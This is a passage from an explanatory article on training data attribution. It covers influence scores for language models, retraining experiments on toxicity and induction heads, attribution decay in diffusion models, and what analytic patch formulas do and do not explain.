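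This is good evidence that the models did not look up these sums, but it is not conclusive. Ranking the whole training set for even one question would take about as much compute as training the model, so the researchers used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If the models had learned the sums from a few rare documents, the sample would probably have missed those documents. Ruis and colleagues think such simple arithmetic is unlikely to have been learned that way. One result also fits their account poorly. In the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, though they warn that this difference may be noise.

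*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which influential documents often supported a fact without stating it, by supplying general expectations about the people or relationships involved. This resembles the rules of thumb in the athlete task, where a name alone gave some indication of the sport.

### Checking attributions by changing the data

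An influence score is an estimate, and testing it requires changing the data and retraining the model. Matlin and colleagues discuss such an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic outputs in a 160-million-parameter model. Leaving out the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores had not distinguished toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

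The model may therefore have learned something from the top-ranked documents other than their obvious theme. Matlin and colleagues add that changing the data can work even if the explanation behind the change is wrong.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) trace parts of a network, rather than its outputs, to training data. They replace $f$ with a measure of how well one component performs its function, and include only that component's weights in the calculation. They applied this method to induction heads, the components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML files, and one was a meaningless string repeated many times.

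Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone, but it only shows that the samples affect when the heads form. With or without the influential samples, the heads eventually became about equally strong. The heads also developed to some extent when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are a "collective property" of the training data, since continuing patterns helps a model predict almost any large body of text.

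### Images that no single example accounts for

Attribution has been less reliable for diffusion models. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues formally defined attribution for these models and checked their estimates against the effects of changing the data. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng and colleagues then found that methods with no theoretical justification did much better than earlier ones. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026), Serrà, Goswami and colleagues still consider existing methods too unreliable for practical use.

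In a paper published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT argue that attribution is also difficult because often no individual piece of training data is responsible for an image. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they attribute an image to a piece of training data only if removing that piece would change the image. To test this without estimates, they built diffusion models from many components, each trained separately on a different part of the data. Switching off every component trained on a particular photograph leaves a model trained without it.

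Let $x$ be a generated image and $x_{-u}$ the image that the model produces after the removal of a unit $u$ of training data. Dai and Gifford's main measure, the counterfactual radius, is the largest change that any single removal can cause:

$$R(x)=\max_u\, d(x,x_{-u}),$$

where $d$ is a distance between images. They trained 24 of these ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law, and they call this attribution decay. One might expect this simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, but the radius also shrank when they removed a fixed fraction of the data each time.

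Some tests removed every image of one person or every work by one artist from the training set. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing industry, describes two examples. When the training set had 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the painter Robert Campin substantially changed a generated image that resembled one of the works under his name. When it had 50,000, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a generated image almost unchanged.

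An ensemble could exaggerate the decay, because each image trains only some of the ensemble's components and the others dilute the image's influence. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits, and found the same decay. However, they tested the larger datasets only with ensembles, and even those datasets are thousands of times smaller than the ones used to train commercial image generators. Nobody has yet shown whether the decay also occurs in language models.

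People often attribute a generated image to the training image it most resembles. In one test, the share of these attributions that were wrong rose towards 100% as the training set grew. Resemblance is therefore poor evidence of where a generated image came from, unless the image is an outright copy.

The experiment with disjoint sets of celebrity faces supports a similar conclusion. If two models with no training images in common turn the same noise into nearly the same face, then neither model needed any particular training image to produce it, though both needed a large set of faces. Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, no single voter's absence would have changed the result, yet the votes still decided it. Dai and Gifford's definition detects only examples that are individually necessary, so a small radius doesn't mean the training data as a whole had no effect on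 the image.

### What the patch formulas explain

For small images, the analytic patch models seem to provide what Dai and Gifford could not find. Kamb and Ganguli call their formula "completely mechanistically interpretable" because it gives the exact weight of every training patch in every pixel. Using it does not require looking inside a network. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses patch comparisons to attribute outputs to training data, even when a generator's weights are not public.

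But a patch's weight in the formula is not the same as its effect on the pixel. Suppose a denoising step gives a pixel the value $D=\sum_i w_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is the value from training patch $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If one removes patch $i$ and rescales the other weights, the pixel changes by

$$D_{-i}-D=\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(D-y_i).$$

If 50 patches have equal weight and one of them differs from the average by 0.1, removing it changes the pixel by only 0.002. By the end of generation, one patch has nearly all the weight, so the formula traces each pixel to a single source. If that patch were missing, the next closest would take its place, and in a large dataset the two may be almost identical. The formula could therefore trace every pixel of an image that Dai and Gifford would call unattributable, because it identifies the material that matches the image, whether or not the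 image would have been much the same without it.

The patch weights are correct by definition for images the formula generates, but for a trained network they are a hypothesis about what it learned from. Testing that hypothesis would require removing the patches from the training data and retraining the network.

The formula often predicts a network's images accurately, but accurate prediction alone does not explain them. In Lukoianov and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best predictor of a network's images was a second network with a different random start, which explains nothing about the first. Biderman and colleagues similarly point out that someone could forecast a model's properties by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, without understanding what drives those properties.

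Kamb and Ganguli's formula explains the networks' behaviour better than a second network would, because it follows from two stated restrictions. It also matched how the networks' images changed when the researchers joined opposite edges, and it accounts for particular errors, such as a third trouser leg.

The formula does not explain how a network produces its outputs. It compares each noisy patch with the whole training set, but a trained network no longer has access to that set and must approximate the result with its weights. Different internal computations could do this equally well. Someone who wants to edit the network, or to know whether it also stores a few whole images, would still have to study its weights. The formula is also less accurate for networks with attention, and there is no equivalent formula for language models.

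### Easy to trace or easy to generalise

Copied outputs are generally much easier to attribute than new ones, partly because of how the terms are defined. Counterfactual memorisation is itself a measure of attribution, because it compares models trained with and without an example. Pai and colleagues describe a memorising model as one that depends very strongly on its particular dataset and a generalising model as one that depends on it very weakly. If a model generalises perfectly in this sense, its outputs can't depend on which examples were in its training set. The experiments add evidence that real models move towards this limit as their datasets grow.

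Duplicates are the main exception. A model trained on 100 copies of a photograph may reproduce it exactly, yet removing one copy would probably change nothing. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, considers whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data included none of Hockney's work. Dai thinks it could, if parodies or glimpses of the painting remained. To attribute a copied output, researchers therefore have to remove every version of the source together. Kaptur says that Dai and Gifford suspect this redundancy causes attribution decay in general. If so, removing duplicates, which usually reduces copying, could also make the remaining outputs easier to attribute.

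Training data and circuit analysis may explain different outputs. *Fact Finding* could not break a memorised fact into meaningful steps, but a fact that only a few documents state should be relatively easy to trace to them. Researchers can describe what an induction head does step by step, but they can't name the documents that made it necessary.

Kinds of data are more promising than single documents for explaining a model's general abilities. For example, repetitive text helps induction heads form faster, and worked solutions influence a model's answers to similar problems. These explanations are less specific, since repetitive text can help explain why a model acquired an ability but not why it wrote a particular sentence. They are also harder to test because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the effect of a group of documents is not the sum of their individual influence scores. To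 measure that effect, researchers have to remove the whole group and retrain the model.
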